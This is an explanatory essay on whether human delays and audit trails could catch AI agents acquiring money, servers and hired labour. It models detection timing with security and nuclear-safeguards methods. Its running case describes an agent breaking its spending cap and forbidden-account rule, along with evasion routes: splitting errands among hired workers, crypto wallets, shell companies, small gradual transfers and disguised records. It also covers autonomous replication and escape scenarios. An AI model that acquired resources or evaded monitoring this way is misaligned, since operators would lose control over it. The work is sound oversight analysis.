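# Human Delays and Audit Trails as a Chance to Detect and Stop AI Resource Acquisition

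## Why might slow people and lasting records help to catch an AI gathering resources?

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person and works toward it with little further instruction. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The model plans steps and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Several agents can share a task, and Marino and Juels (2025) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that such groups can work at a scale and speed far beyond people. Payment companies and software developers are building ways for agents to hold and spend money, some using ordinary bank accounts and cards and others using cryptocurrency, which moves between users without a bank.

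An agent that can buy things can also acquire resources, meaning money, computing power, credentials, equipment or paid labour that it can use for further action. The usual reason for expecting an AI to do this is that resources make nearly every goal easier to reach. An agent told to sell shirts can sell more of them with a larger advertising budget, and an agent told to solve an equation can try more approaches on more servers. In Marino and Juels's summary of the argument, instrumental goals, which a system pursues as a means to its final goal, therefore tend to converge on resources. The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which therefore tries to take control of the world's resources. The argument applies even if the system has no greed or malice, but it doesn't establish how strongly any particular agent will behave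 this way.

The same behaviour can have more ordinary causes. Developers may write an objective that leaves a shortcut open. Marino and Juels see a risk that cryptocurrency will often be that shortcut, because it lets an agent raise capital, buy goods and hire helpers in the real world. A person may also ask an agent to gather resources. In their example, an operator tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme. They also mention a real agent, under development at the Chinese company Alibaba, that began mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

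Operators can set a resource cap, which limits what an AI agent may hold or spend, such as $500 on a card or two rented servers. If the cap is only written into the agent's instructions, it works only if the agent complies. Operators can instead build it into the card or server account, so that software refuses anything above the limit. A built-in cap also protects against honest mistakes. Marino and Juels describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. A hard limit on its wallet would have blocked that transfer.

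Even a hard limit covers only the accounts it applies to, so an agent could get round it by having people or firms obtain things on its behalf. For example, a freelancer could rent a server in her own name and give the agent the password, and a customer could pay the freelancer instead of the agent. The agent's own balance would stay under the cap while the resources it controls grew. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a July 2026 commentary by an Iranian attorney, takes from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen the principle that an arrangement should be judged by who has control, whatever the paperwork shows. That principle fits this problem well, because a cap on holdings counts only what is in the agent's name.

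A market for such help already exists. In February 2026, Clark (2026) asked in *Import AI 443* what would happen once agents began to post paid bounties for humans to do tasks. The JURIST commentary describes a website, RentAHuman, where they do this. An agent searches a list of people by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays once it is done. The tasks so far are small, such as checking that a shop address exists or watering a tree. The platform claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, but that figure doesn't show how many people have done paid work.

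### The claim and its three premises

People are slower than software, and the institutions they work in keep records, so an AI agent that has to go through them might expose itself before it has gathered much. A human-mediated step is one that cannot finish until a person acts, such as a signature, a delivery or a manual account check. Human latency is the time such a step takes because a person must act. If a contract arrives on Friday evening and the manager signs it on Monday, the weekend is human latency. An audit trail is the set of records an action leaves, such as logs, payment records, contracts and reports to authorities.

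The claim rests on three separate premises.

1. Some of the steps the agent needs must wait for people.
2. Those steps leave records, which the agent can neither prevent nor erase.
3. Someone reads the records and has the power to stop what follows.

The wait must also last longer than it takes someone to notice the record and act on it.

Banks are the most familiar place where all three premises could hold at once. Marino and Juels call them a chokepoint because ordinary currency generally has to pass through financial institutions, and those institutions, or the governments that oversee them, can monitor payments, halt them or freeze the accounts. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's identity before or during a business relationship, can delay a new customer. A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report of suspected crime that a bank or similar firm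 files with a government financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses such reports. Filing an SAR alerts the authorities but does not itself freeze an account.

### A running case

Suppose a company gives an agent $500 to run a small online shop and tells it not to spend more or open any accounts. The agent breaks both instructions. It opens a payment account, receives money from undisclosed sales, rents servers, hires a person through an online marketplace, and has equipment delivered to that person, who signs for it and plugs it in. Every step is an ordinary commercial transaction. An AI agent has no legal identity, as JURIST points out, so some person or company has to be responsible for each contract.

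| Step | Record it leaves | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account | Application, identity documents, result of the KYC check | Bank or payment firm |
| Receives money | Payer, amount and time of each transfer; an SAR if the bank grows suspicious | Bank; financial intelligence unit if the bank files an SAR |
| Rents servers | Rental agreement, invoices, log-in and usage logs | Server provider |
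| Hires a person | Job listing, messages, payment record | Marketplace and worker |
| Takes delivery of equipment | Order, invoice, shipping record, signature | Seller and courier |

No single row would alarm a reasonable reader. The bank has a new business customer with modest takings, and the courier has a signed receipt. To recognize the problem, someone would have to see these records together and know that the agent's operator had forbidden all of this activity. The bank and the courier know nothing about the operator's instructions. The operator may have its own logs of the agent's actions, and these could cover every step if the agent worked through tools the operator records.

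The JURIST commentary describes a similar scattering among hired workers. It gives the example of an agent told to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent asks one worker to check what time someone leaves a building, a second to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside a different address. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and whoever instructed it can put the answers together. The example is a lawyer's hypothetical, but it shows how many workers could carry out a plan without any of them understanding it.

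### How each premise can fail

Human delay can help to catch an AI gathering resources only if the AI has to wait for people. An agent could create a cryptocurrency wallet in software, without applying to a bank, and use it to rent servers from a firm that accepts the payment automatically. Both transactions would leave records that an investigator could read later, but the agent would have its servers within minutes. An automatic spending limit might still stop it, but human delay would have played no part.

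The delivery step is harder to speed up in this way, at least for now. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation about self-sufficient AI, one participant argues that the humanoid robots now on sale are much worse than people at handling objects. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and the robots lack the human hand's touch sensors and freedom of movement. This supports the first premise for unpacking and installing hardware, but not for opening an account or renting a server, which involve no physical handling.

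The second premise fails if a person acts slowly but leaves nothing for an outsider to find. If a worker takes a week to lend the agent an existing account for cash, the delay doesn't help anyone detect the agent. More often, perhaps, a record will exist but not identify the party behind it. For example, Bitcoin and Ethereum balances belong to addresses derived from cryptographic keys, with no name attached. Marino and Juels warn that this may make it hard to tell an agent's transactions from a human's, let alone trace them to an operator.

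Cryptocurrency also shows how the third premise can fail when the second holds. Anyone can look up the amounts and addresses in most transactions, so the audit trail is more open than a bank's, but in general nobody can freeze the account, halt the payment or reverse it. Marino and Juels describe some exceptions: exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can check identities, firms that hold customers' keys can intervene, and some issuers of stablecoins (tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar) can freeze funds. They add that users can often avoid these controls by picking a lax exchange or a service that mixes payments together. The third premise can also fail because no one with authority looks at the records. On RentAHuman, according to the JURIST commentary, the system releases payment automatically once a task is marked complete, and no human at the platform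 sees enough to know what the tasks accomplish together.

The claim needs all three premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise held in four out of five acquisitions, and the failures were independent, all three would hold in about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Real failures are unlikely to be independent. The same bank tends to supply the delay, the record and the power to freeze funds, which raises the figure. An agent that can choose its route may choose one where a premise fails, which lowers it.

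### Two positions on human institutions

Much of the disagreement about this claim comes from a broader disagreement about whether human institutions can restrain a very capable AI at all.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that slow people and lasting records can help to catch an AI gathering resources. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe "speed limits" at each stage between a new AI method and its effects on society. People have to change their habits, organisations their procedures, and legislatures their laws. They cite electrification as one precedent. Its productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station, and came only once factory owners had reorganised their entire plants around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI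 to spread over decades too.

That part of the argument concerns how quickly society adopts a technology, and an agent does not have to wait for factories to reorganise before it rents a server. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety bears more directly on resource acquisition. They describe a causal chain in which growing capability leads to greater power, which leads to loss of control. They write that people who worry about superintelligence despair of breaking the first link and so try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would break that link by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous power. They would use audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt operations at a set threshold, and the rule that no system gets more access than its task requires, among other measures. They count existing financial controls among several layers of protection.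 In a follow-up in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also say that a reader can accept either their economic argument or their safety argument without the other.

They answer the paperclip maximiser argument by saying that an organisation would never give such a system control over anything important. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it reached a position of trust. An AI might behave well until it had enough power, but they treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on during testing and after release. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they think that in most settings the person would end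 up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor. For them, the third premise can therefore mean only that people read the records selectively and step in when something looks wrong. In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they favour measures that make society more resilient and discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in them.

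Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares part of this view but expects much faster change. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and can order materials and direct people. He still expects the outside world to slow it down, because some things, including "anything involving communicating with people", can only happen so fast. He also lists human constraints, such as laws and the behaviour of governments.

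Two of Amodei's qualifications matter a great deal for an agent that has already broken its cap. First, he is writing about the benefits of AI and assumes a system that does not want to break laws or harm people, so legal constraints slow it partly because it respects them. With an unaligned AI, he remarks, "we're back to talking about risks". Second, he expects intelligence to find ways around many obstacles over time. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, goes further and questions how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of his bottlenecks.

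Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI well beyond human ability would have too many routes into the physical world for anyone to close. They write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of the book's online supplement, that such an AI might not need robots, and that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough. They attribute the belief that an AI is stuck inside its computer to people's failure to imagine it being even as resourceful as they themselves would be in its place.

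Another page of the supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, gives the example of a woman named Alice who follows an AI's instructions to build something no human could design, and so does many things she does not understand. The AI acts on the world through her. It need not have deceived or manipulated her, although Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently smart AI probably could. They argue that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that people give up the safety as soon as they let it act.

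The book also tells the story of Sable, an escaped AI that gathers strength over a series of steps. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* the two authors explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones, partly because readers would have found a faster one less believable. They say they could have had Sable reach superintelligence almost at once, and that they wanted to convey how many options it would have. The steps in the story are therefore not a forecast of how long human institutions would delay a real system.

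In the running case, the two positions differ most over the hired worker. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the institutions around her, such as the bank that pays her and the marketplace that found her the job, to limit what the agent can do through her. Yudkowsky and Soares would see her as another Alice, and would say that the time she takes to unpack the equipment protects no one unless somebody understands what the equipment is for.

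## How can we tell whether there is time to stop it?

Engineers who protect nuclear sites and computer networks have long compared the delays an intruder faces with the time defenders need to respond. Their methods also apply to an AI agent, with a few changes.

### Protection time, detection and reaction

The simplest version comes from Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, who introduced what he calls time-based security in 1999. He measures every part of a defence in units of time. Protection time (P) is how long a barrier holds an intruder up, detection time (D) is how long the defenders take to notice the attack, and reaction time (R) is how long they then take to stop it. By his rule a system is secure if

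P > D + R

His example is a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P is zero. The alarm detects the noise within a second, so D is 1 second. It then calls the police, who check the call and send a car. The robbers assume this takes at least two minutes, so R is 120 seconds. They therefore have D + R, or 121 seconds, in the shop before the police arrive. If the glass could hold for three minutes, the police would arrive before anyone got in.

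When P is zero, Schwartau calls D + R the exposure time, and the shop's insurers would want to know how much a robber can carry off in two minutes. He recommends the same approach for computer networks, because nobody can say how long a firewall will hold. In his example, software detects an intrusion in 10 seconds, the alert takes two minutes to reach a member of staff, she takes five minutes to get to where she can act, and the repair takes two more. The exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He writes that he allows only five minutes for the journey "so as not to embarrass" his audiences. He also mentions that the alert alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

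P is the time an AI agent still needs to finish acquiring resources when a record appears. D, the detection lag, runs from the making of the record until a reviewer recognises what it shows. R, the response time, runs from then until the acquisition stops. Human delays can lengthen all three. A manager who takes a week to sign a contract lengthens P, a bank analyst with a week's backlog lengthens D, and a finance director on holiday lengthens R. Human delays therefore leave time to stop the agent only if the people it is waiting for are slower than the people trying to catch it.

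### Detections that come too late

Unlike a shop window, which is a single barrier, an acquisition has several steps, and each can leave its own record. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a method for sequences like this. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a version simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator, and *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2007), written for a training course, describes a later one.

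An analyst lists the tasks an intruder must complete, how long each takes, and how likely the guards are to detect it. She then finds the critical detection point, the last point at which detection still leaves time to respond. Sandia National Laboratories defines the probability of interruption as the cumulative chance of detection up to and including that point, so even reliable detection after it does not raise the probability.

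The easiest way to find the critical detection point is to work backwards from the end. In an example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a workshop module, the guards need 100 seconds to respond. The thief's last three tasks are leaving through an emergency exit (10 seconds), reaching the fence (30 seconds) and climbing out over it (10 seconds), which take only 50 seconds in total. Adding the task before them, releasing the ties that hold down the container he wants (60 seconds), brings the total to 110. The guards can therefore catch him if they detect him as he starts on the ties, but not if they first notice him at the exit.

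The same calculation applies to the agent that runs a small online shop and breaks its $500 cap. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The acquisition is complete on day 30, when the equipment arrives and the hired worker plugs it in.

| Step | Days it takes | Day it ends | Days then remaining | Chance that its record leads to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an account | 2 | 2 | 28 | 10% |
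| Receives money | 5 | 7 | 23 | 20% |
| Rents servers | 3 | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| Hires a person | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20% |
| Takes delivery of equipment | 10 | 30 | 0 | 10% |

Each record appears at the end of its step. If pᵢ is the chance that record i leads to detection, and the detections are independent, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms after it, which here are the chances of missing each record. Over all five steps, the chance of missing every record is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.47, so the chance of detection at some point is 53%.

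That figure includes detections that come too late to stop the acquisition. If D + R is 12 days, the first three records leave enough time (28, 23 and 20 days), but the record of the hiring leaves only 10. Only the first three steps count, so the chance of a halt is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 35%. If D + R is 8 days, the hiring record counts too and the chance rises to 48%. If D + R is 30 days, the chance is zero, because even the bank's record of the new account leaves only 28. The delivery receipt never helps, since the agent already has everything by the time the worker signs for it.

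The position of a human delay in the sequence also matters, because the delay helps monitors only if it comes after a record they can act on. If D + R is 12 days and delivery takes 13 days instead of 10, the hiring record leaves monitors 13 days, and the chance of a halt rises from 35% to 48%. Three extra days at the bank before the account opened would not change the chance of a halt, because in this example the record appears only once the account is open.

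Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives a physical example of the same effect. Five armed attackers need 155 seconds to steal two containers, and the guards need 140 seconds to respond. The guards have enough time only if they detect the attackers crossing the perimeter fence, which they will probably miss, so the protection is rated "very low". The site then installs cameras and a second door, and fits restraints that take the attackers 60 seconds to cut. Guards alerted by the break-in at the building door now have 160 seconds instead of 100, and the rating rises to "very high". The restraints help because they delay the attackers by a minute after the alarm has gone off, even though they would not stop the attackers on their own.

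The module also separates detection (sensing that something has happened) from assessment (correctly judging it to be hostile). Bank software might flag one of the agent's payments, but an analyst might then look at the shop's modest takings and close the case. The percentages in the table have to account for both stages. If software flags 40% of such payments and analysts correctly judge half of those to be hostile, the percentage in the table should be 20%.

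### Deadlines from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, must decide how often to inspect. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) bases its timing requirements on conversion time, the time a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the country has already built its facilities, tested its methods and finished the rest of the bomb. This assumption is cautious because it makes P short.

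An earlier edition of the glossary used such estimates to set fixed deadlines for detection. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that inspectors aimed to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The 2022 edition's definition of detection time gives no such deadlines, and the agency now plans inspections country by country.

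Cochran, who worked on nuclear policy at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the deadlines were too long. A country with plutonium metal could finish its bomb parts in 10 days, well before the month was up. He found the estimate of 7 to 10 days realistic because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. But he thought even detection within 10 days would come too late, because the agency's staff would still have to write a report for its board, and the board would have to go to the UN Security Council before diplomatic pressure could begin. In Schwartau's terms, a detection deadline equal to the conversion time uses up all of P and leaves nothing for R. Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold enough of these separated materials for a bomb,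 since no inspection could give timely warning.

A deadline also depends on how much material counts as dangerous. The IAEA's threshold is a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Cochran argues that it should be about one eighth of that, and notes that a lower threshold could significantly change the conversion times.

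Anyone monitoring an AI agent has to make a similar choice about which outcome they are trying to prevent. The example above treats day 30 as the end, but the company might care most about keeping the agent off rented servers, which the agent has by day 10. That leaves 8 days after the account record and 3 after the payment record. With D + R at 12 days, or even at 8, the chance of a halt before the agent has its servers is zero, even though the records and the people who read them are the same as before.

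Nuclear inspectors also distinguish two speeds of diversion. In an abrupt diversion, a country takes a significant quantity at once. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. The IAEA looks for abrupt diversion by, for example, inspecting between the main stocktakings, and for protracted diversion by checking whether the accounts balance over the whole period.

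An agent could take $5,000 in one transfer or $50 a day for 100 days. By the time the single transfer is recorded, the agent has the money, so only a check before payment could stop it. The small transfers leave plenty of time, but each one is less conspicuous. If each has an independent 1% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of the 100 is 63%. If D + R is 30 days, only the first 69 transfers leave enough time to stop the agent before it reaches $5,000, so the chance of stopping it is 50%. If the monitor ignores every transfer below $1,000, the chance is zero.

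Ordinary accounting errors can also hide small amounts. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used fuel, and according to Cochran, their measured stocks typically differ from their books by 0.5 to 1% of the plutonium that passes through. In a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is 4 to 8 kilograms of plutonium, so a country could take up to a significant quantity in a year with little risk that inspectors would notice. Similarly, if an online shop's server bill normally varies by $100 a month, an extra $50 would not stand out.

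### Detection without a response

*When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) uses a hijacking to show why reaction time should be a separate part of the calculation. On Monday 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome took over the plane and headed for Geneva. He told ground control what he had done, so the authorities did not have to detect the hijacking themselves. He landed at 6:02 a.m. At the time, the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, so it could not provide an escort.

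The same thing could happen with an AI agent. A company's monitoring software might detect on a Friday evening that the agent has opened a bank account, while the only person with authority to freeze the account is away until Monday. If R is 30 days, the chance of a halt is zero even when D is zero and every record leads to detection.

R can also vary with the calendar. If D + R is normally 8 days and a long weekend adds three, the hiring record no longer leaves enough time, and the chance of a halt falls from 48% to 35%. The long weekend might also delay the courier, which would restore some of that time, but it would not delay an automated server rental.

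### Testing the assumptions

The 35% figure assumes, among other things, that the detections are independent, so that missing one record does not change the chance of catching another. In practice, the same bank analyst might see both the account application and the payments, and might miss both for the same reason. If D + R is 12 days, the chance of a halt is 20% when the detections overlap completely, which is the chance from the best single record, and 40% when they never overlap, because the separate chances then add up. Oak Ridge National Laboratory avoids this problem in its quicker, non-numerical method by rating a whole scenario by its best step, which corresponds to the lower figure. A reviewer who sees several records together might also recognise a pattern that none of them shows alone, which could raise the chance above 40%.

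The calculation also treats D + R and the length of each step as known. Bennett's method, as Sandia's course describes it, lets the analyst enter an average and a standard deviation for the delays and the response instead of fixed values. An average alone can mislead. If D + R is 4 days half the time and 30 days the other half, the average of 17 days gives a 35% chance of a halt. The true chance is 24%, the average of 48% at 4 days and 0% at 30 days, because the quick responses raise the chance by less than the slow ones lower it.

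Good data on these times are scarce. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security breaches up to 2016 and found 1,795 cases of hacking or malicious software. Only 150 gave an exact time to discovery, and only five gave an exact time for the theft of data. In the four cases with exact figures for both, the attacker had taken the data before the victim discovered the breach, so P was shorter than D alone. Four cases are far too few to show what is normal. Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns that calculated results can suggest more accuracy than the data support, and this also applies to any percentage calculated for an AI agent.

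Another assumption is that a timely response stops the agent completely. Sandia National Laboratories distinguishes interruption, in which guards reach an intruder in time, from neutralization, in which they gain control of the situation. A bank could freeze the agent's account while servers the agent has already paid for keep running. If only 60% of timely responses stop the agent completely, a 35% chance of interruption gives a 21% chance of success (0.35 × 0.6).

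Sandia's slides describe a shortcut of this kind as "now-discredited". It estimates the second probability with a crude model, then multiplies the two probabilities. According to the slides, current practice is to simulate the attack in detail. Care is also needed with an AI agent, because the later a halt comes, the stronger the agent is. With D + R at 12 days, a response to the account record takes effect on day 14, when the agent has money and servers. A response to the server record takes effect on day 22, when the agent also has a worker who may hold passwords for it. A single figure of 60% is therefore unlikely to be right for both responses.

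The assumption that the agent does not adapt is probably the weakest. Sandia National Laboratories accounts for adaptation by examining every path an intruder might take and rating the whole site by the least protected one. By that standard, if the agent could pay for servers with cryptocurrency and have them within minutes, the rating would be close to zero despite the 35% chance on the bank route. This method is deliberately pessimistic, since a real agent may not know which records people read or how fast they respond. But an agent that works inside a company may know a good deal. The course describes insiders as formidable because their knowledge, access and authority can let them bypass parts of the protection.

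An adaptive opponent can also interfere with the records. The IAEA lists several methods of concealment, including false accounts, dummy items in place of missing ones, and borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection. An agent could do something similar by moving money back into the company's account before each month-end check. It could also acquire resources through several channels at once, whereas the calculation above covers only one.

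Farhang and Grossklags treat adaptation as a game. An attacker repeatedly tries to take over a system, and a defender repeatedly checks it and resets it after finding a compromise. Each move counts against the player who makes it, and each player chooses how often to move based on what the other does. The outcome is the share of time the defender controls the system, so it can't be compared directly with the chance of a halt.

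Their results depend strongly on how often the defender checks. If checks are frequent compared with attacks, the defender's share of control is

(t_A − t_D/2 − d − r) / t_A

where t_A is the time between attacks, t_D the time between checks, d the detection time and r the reaction time. Protection time p does not appear. If checks are rare, the share is (t_A + 2p) / 2t_D, and detection and reaction times drop out instead.

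Suppose that attacks come every 100 days, p is 10 days, and d + r is 12 days. If the defender checks every 40 days, it is in control 68% of the time. Halving d + r raises that to 74%, but doubling p has no effect. If the defender checks every 200 days, it is in control 30% of the time. Doubling p then raises that to 35%, and halving d + r has no effect. An organisation that rarely checks its records therefore gains little from responding faster.

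The attacker does best by attacking less often when checks are frequent and as often as the model allows when they are rare. Frequent attacks can make checking not worthwhile for the defender. In one numerical example, Farhang and Grossklags find an equilibrium with an attack every 14.9 units of time and a check every 28.9. At these rates, neither side gains by changing its schedule, and their formula gives the defender control about 36% of the time. Checking more often would give the defender more control, but not enough to justify the cost.

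The game also simplifies by assuming that both sides move at regular intervals, that p, d and r never change, and that a check always finds a completed compromise. The defender cannot detect an attack in progress, which is why protection time has no effect when checks are frequent. The attacker keeps control from the moment it succeeds until the defender next checks and responds, and a longer p delays that period but doesn't shorten it. An audit trail could make earlier detection possible, because the bank records a new account weeks before the equipment arrives. If someone reads that record in time, the delay gives them a chance to stop the attack.

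## Which ways of getting money, computers and labour still depend on people?

In the invented schedule for the online shop, every step took between 2 and 10 days. A real agent's waits would depend on which route it chose and on what causes each wait. Some waits are physical, such as the time a courier needs to carry a server across a country. Others exist because the law requires a check or a named person. The rest are habits, like a manager signing contracts only on Mondays, and a firm can drop those once it has a reason to, such as wanting AI agents as customers.

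### Bank accounts, wallets and companies

Marino and Juels note that US law requires banks to carry out KYC checks, but this does not mean a person has to do them. If software can compare a passport with a photograph and a name with a sanctions list, an analyst needs to act only when something fails to match.

JURIST's commentary gives an example of how fast such a check can be. When its author tried to sign up for RentAHuman from Iran, the site told him during registration that tasks were not available in his country. The site blocked him before he had accepted any tasks, with no human delay or detection lag. But the rule was based only on nationality, so an agent applying in the name of someone from an accepted country would have passed.

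The law requires a bank's customer to have a legal identity, which an AI agent lacks. To get an account, the agent needs a person willing to lend a name, a stolen or forged identity, or an account that someone has already opened. Finding a willing person may well take longer than the bank's check. An agent may be able to avoid this wait, though. Marino and Juels mention several products that let agents make purchases through a consumer's existing bank account or card network. An agent with that access doesn't have to apply for an account, and the bank sees only spending by a customer it has already checked.

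Anyone can set up a cryptocurrency wallet without applying to an institution. Marino and Juels describe free toolkits that let agents manage wallets, and point out that an agent could also build its own tools using public programming libraries. Some tests of whether an AI could copy itself include setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

An agent may still need people when it puts money into its wallet or spends it. One agent, Terminal of Truths, received a wallet holding a novelty token and promoted the token until the agent's holdings were worth over $1 million. It needed people to buy the token, but nobody had to approve it as a customer. An open standard called x402 lets websites charge agents directly in stablecoins. The more sellers accept these payments, the less often an agent will need an exchange, which might check its identity.

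Most cryptocurrency payments can't be reversed, but banks can often reverse a transfer, so a halt on day 14 might still recover money that the agent received by bank transfer on day 7.

Registering a company takes only a little longer than creating a wallet. Companies House, Britain's company register, says online registration usually takes 24 hours. Since November 2025 new directors have also had to verify their identity, so a real person must be involved, but that person may have to act only once. After that, the AI agent can rent servers and sign contracts in the company's name, and the public register lists a director and an address but not who makes the decisions.

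In a 1986 thought experiment described in JURIST, Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers, and buys back its own shares until it has no owner. He thought outsiders would hardly notice. If he was right, a company's register entry could remain accurate on paper long after the people behind it had stopped running it.

### Is paying for computing power an easy point to block?

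A server rental can be completed in minutes if the provider accepts the customer and the payment automatically. In the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024) argues that an AI able to pay for its own servers could spread in a way that people would struggle to reverse. It would open an account with a cloud provider, pay for a machine, install a copy of itself and repeat the process. In his example, renting a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, costs $1 an hour. If the AI can reliably earn that much, each copy can pay for itself.

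Commenters on the post disagreed about where to stop such an AI. One thought it would be hard to prevent the AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to prevent it from paying for computing power. The same side argued that an AI becomes easier to detect as it grows, because anyone spending large sums has to satisfy the police and many curious people. This argument has some merit. Renting a server also requires a continuing account with a provider, who can close it without finding the AI or understanding its purpose.

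In *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, Wijk thought that shutting down every such operation might be "quite tough". He pointed to the many untracked GPUs around the world, including ordinary gaming cards, and to the many places that sell or rent them with minimal identity checks. An AI could recruit people to buy chips in shops, route parcels through intermediaries, or have someone set up a sham start-up as the buyer. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, he expected that another country might keep laxer ones. Another participant reported having rented three servers, each with eight high-end GPUs, the week before without any KYC check. We can't tell from one rental how common this was, but it does mean that renting such servers didn't always require an identity check in 2024.

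Wijk still thought the world could limit the scale of these operations and shut them out of most of the GPU supply, and he would have been surprised to see them compete with legitimate firms. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the threshold, since it may be fairly easy to keep an AI from getting ten thousand GPUs but impossible to keep it from getting even one. The online shop's agent has a $500 cap, so even one extra server is a breach.

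A large model's size makes some purchases more conspicuous. One participant guessed that a future model might occupy about 5 terabytes even when compressed, so a single running copy would need 8 to 12 servers with eight GPUs each, or 64 to 96 GPUs. An ordinary data-centre connection might be enough to link them, although by Wijk's own rough calculation it is borderline. If it is enough, the servers need not come from a single provider, and no provider would necessarily see the whole purchase. These requirements would not slow down an agent that only needs a server for some other job.

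According to another comment on Segerie's post, a profitable company could let its AI rent more servers as demand grows, because doing it by hand is a nuisance. This may be the harder problem, since each step would be lawful and authorised. If many companies did this, a provider that saw an AI renting servers would have no reason to suspect a problem, and only the customer's own records would show which rentals it had allowed.

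Identity checks would at least link cloud accounts to named customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have recorded details such as customers' names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they connected from. They would also have reported some cases in which foreign customers trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. Without such a rule, each provider largely decides how much identifying information to ask for.

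Even a final rule along these lines would have covered only foreign customers, not an American who rented a server for an agent. It also would not necessarily have made anyone wait, because providers could have automated most of the checks. Its value would have been better records and a clearer duty to keep them.

### Hiring people through software

Hiring seems the route most likely to depend on people, since the agent is buying a person's time. The best evidence on how agents hire comes from RentAHuman. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 task offers publicly visible there on 20 February 2026, the oldest of which was 15 days old. Together the offers advertised 12,049 places for workers, because one offer can seek hundreds of people for the same task.

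Each offer carried an identifier whose first letters depended on how the poster had connected to the site. By this test, 204 offers came from web browsers. Another 52 came through the site's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests directly, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Mehta and Deshkumar call the API and MCP offers programmatic, and together these make up 99 offers, or 32.7% of the total.

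That percentage doesn't show how many employers were AIs, because a person can use an API or tell an AI model exactly what to post through MCP, and a program can operate a browser and look like a person. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably treat 32.7% as a lower bound on programmatic activity, but the share of offers from agents acting on their own initiative could be higher or lower. The site's own label did not help distinguish agents from people, since it described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including every programmatic one.

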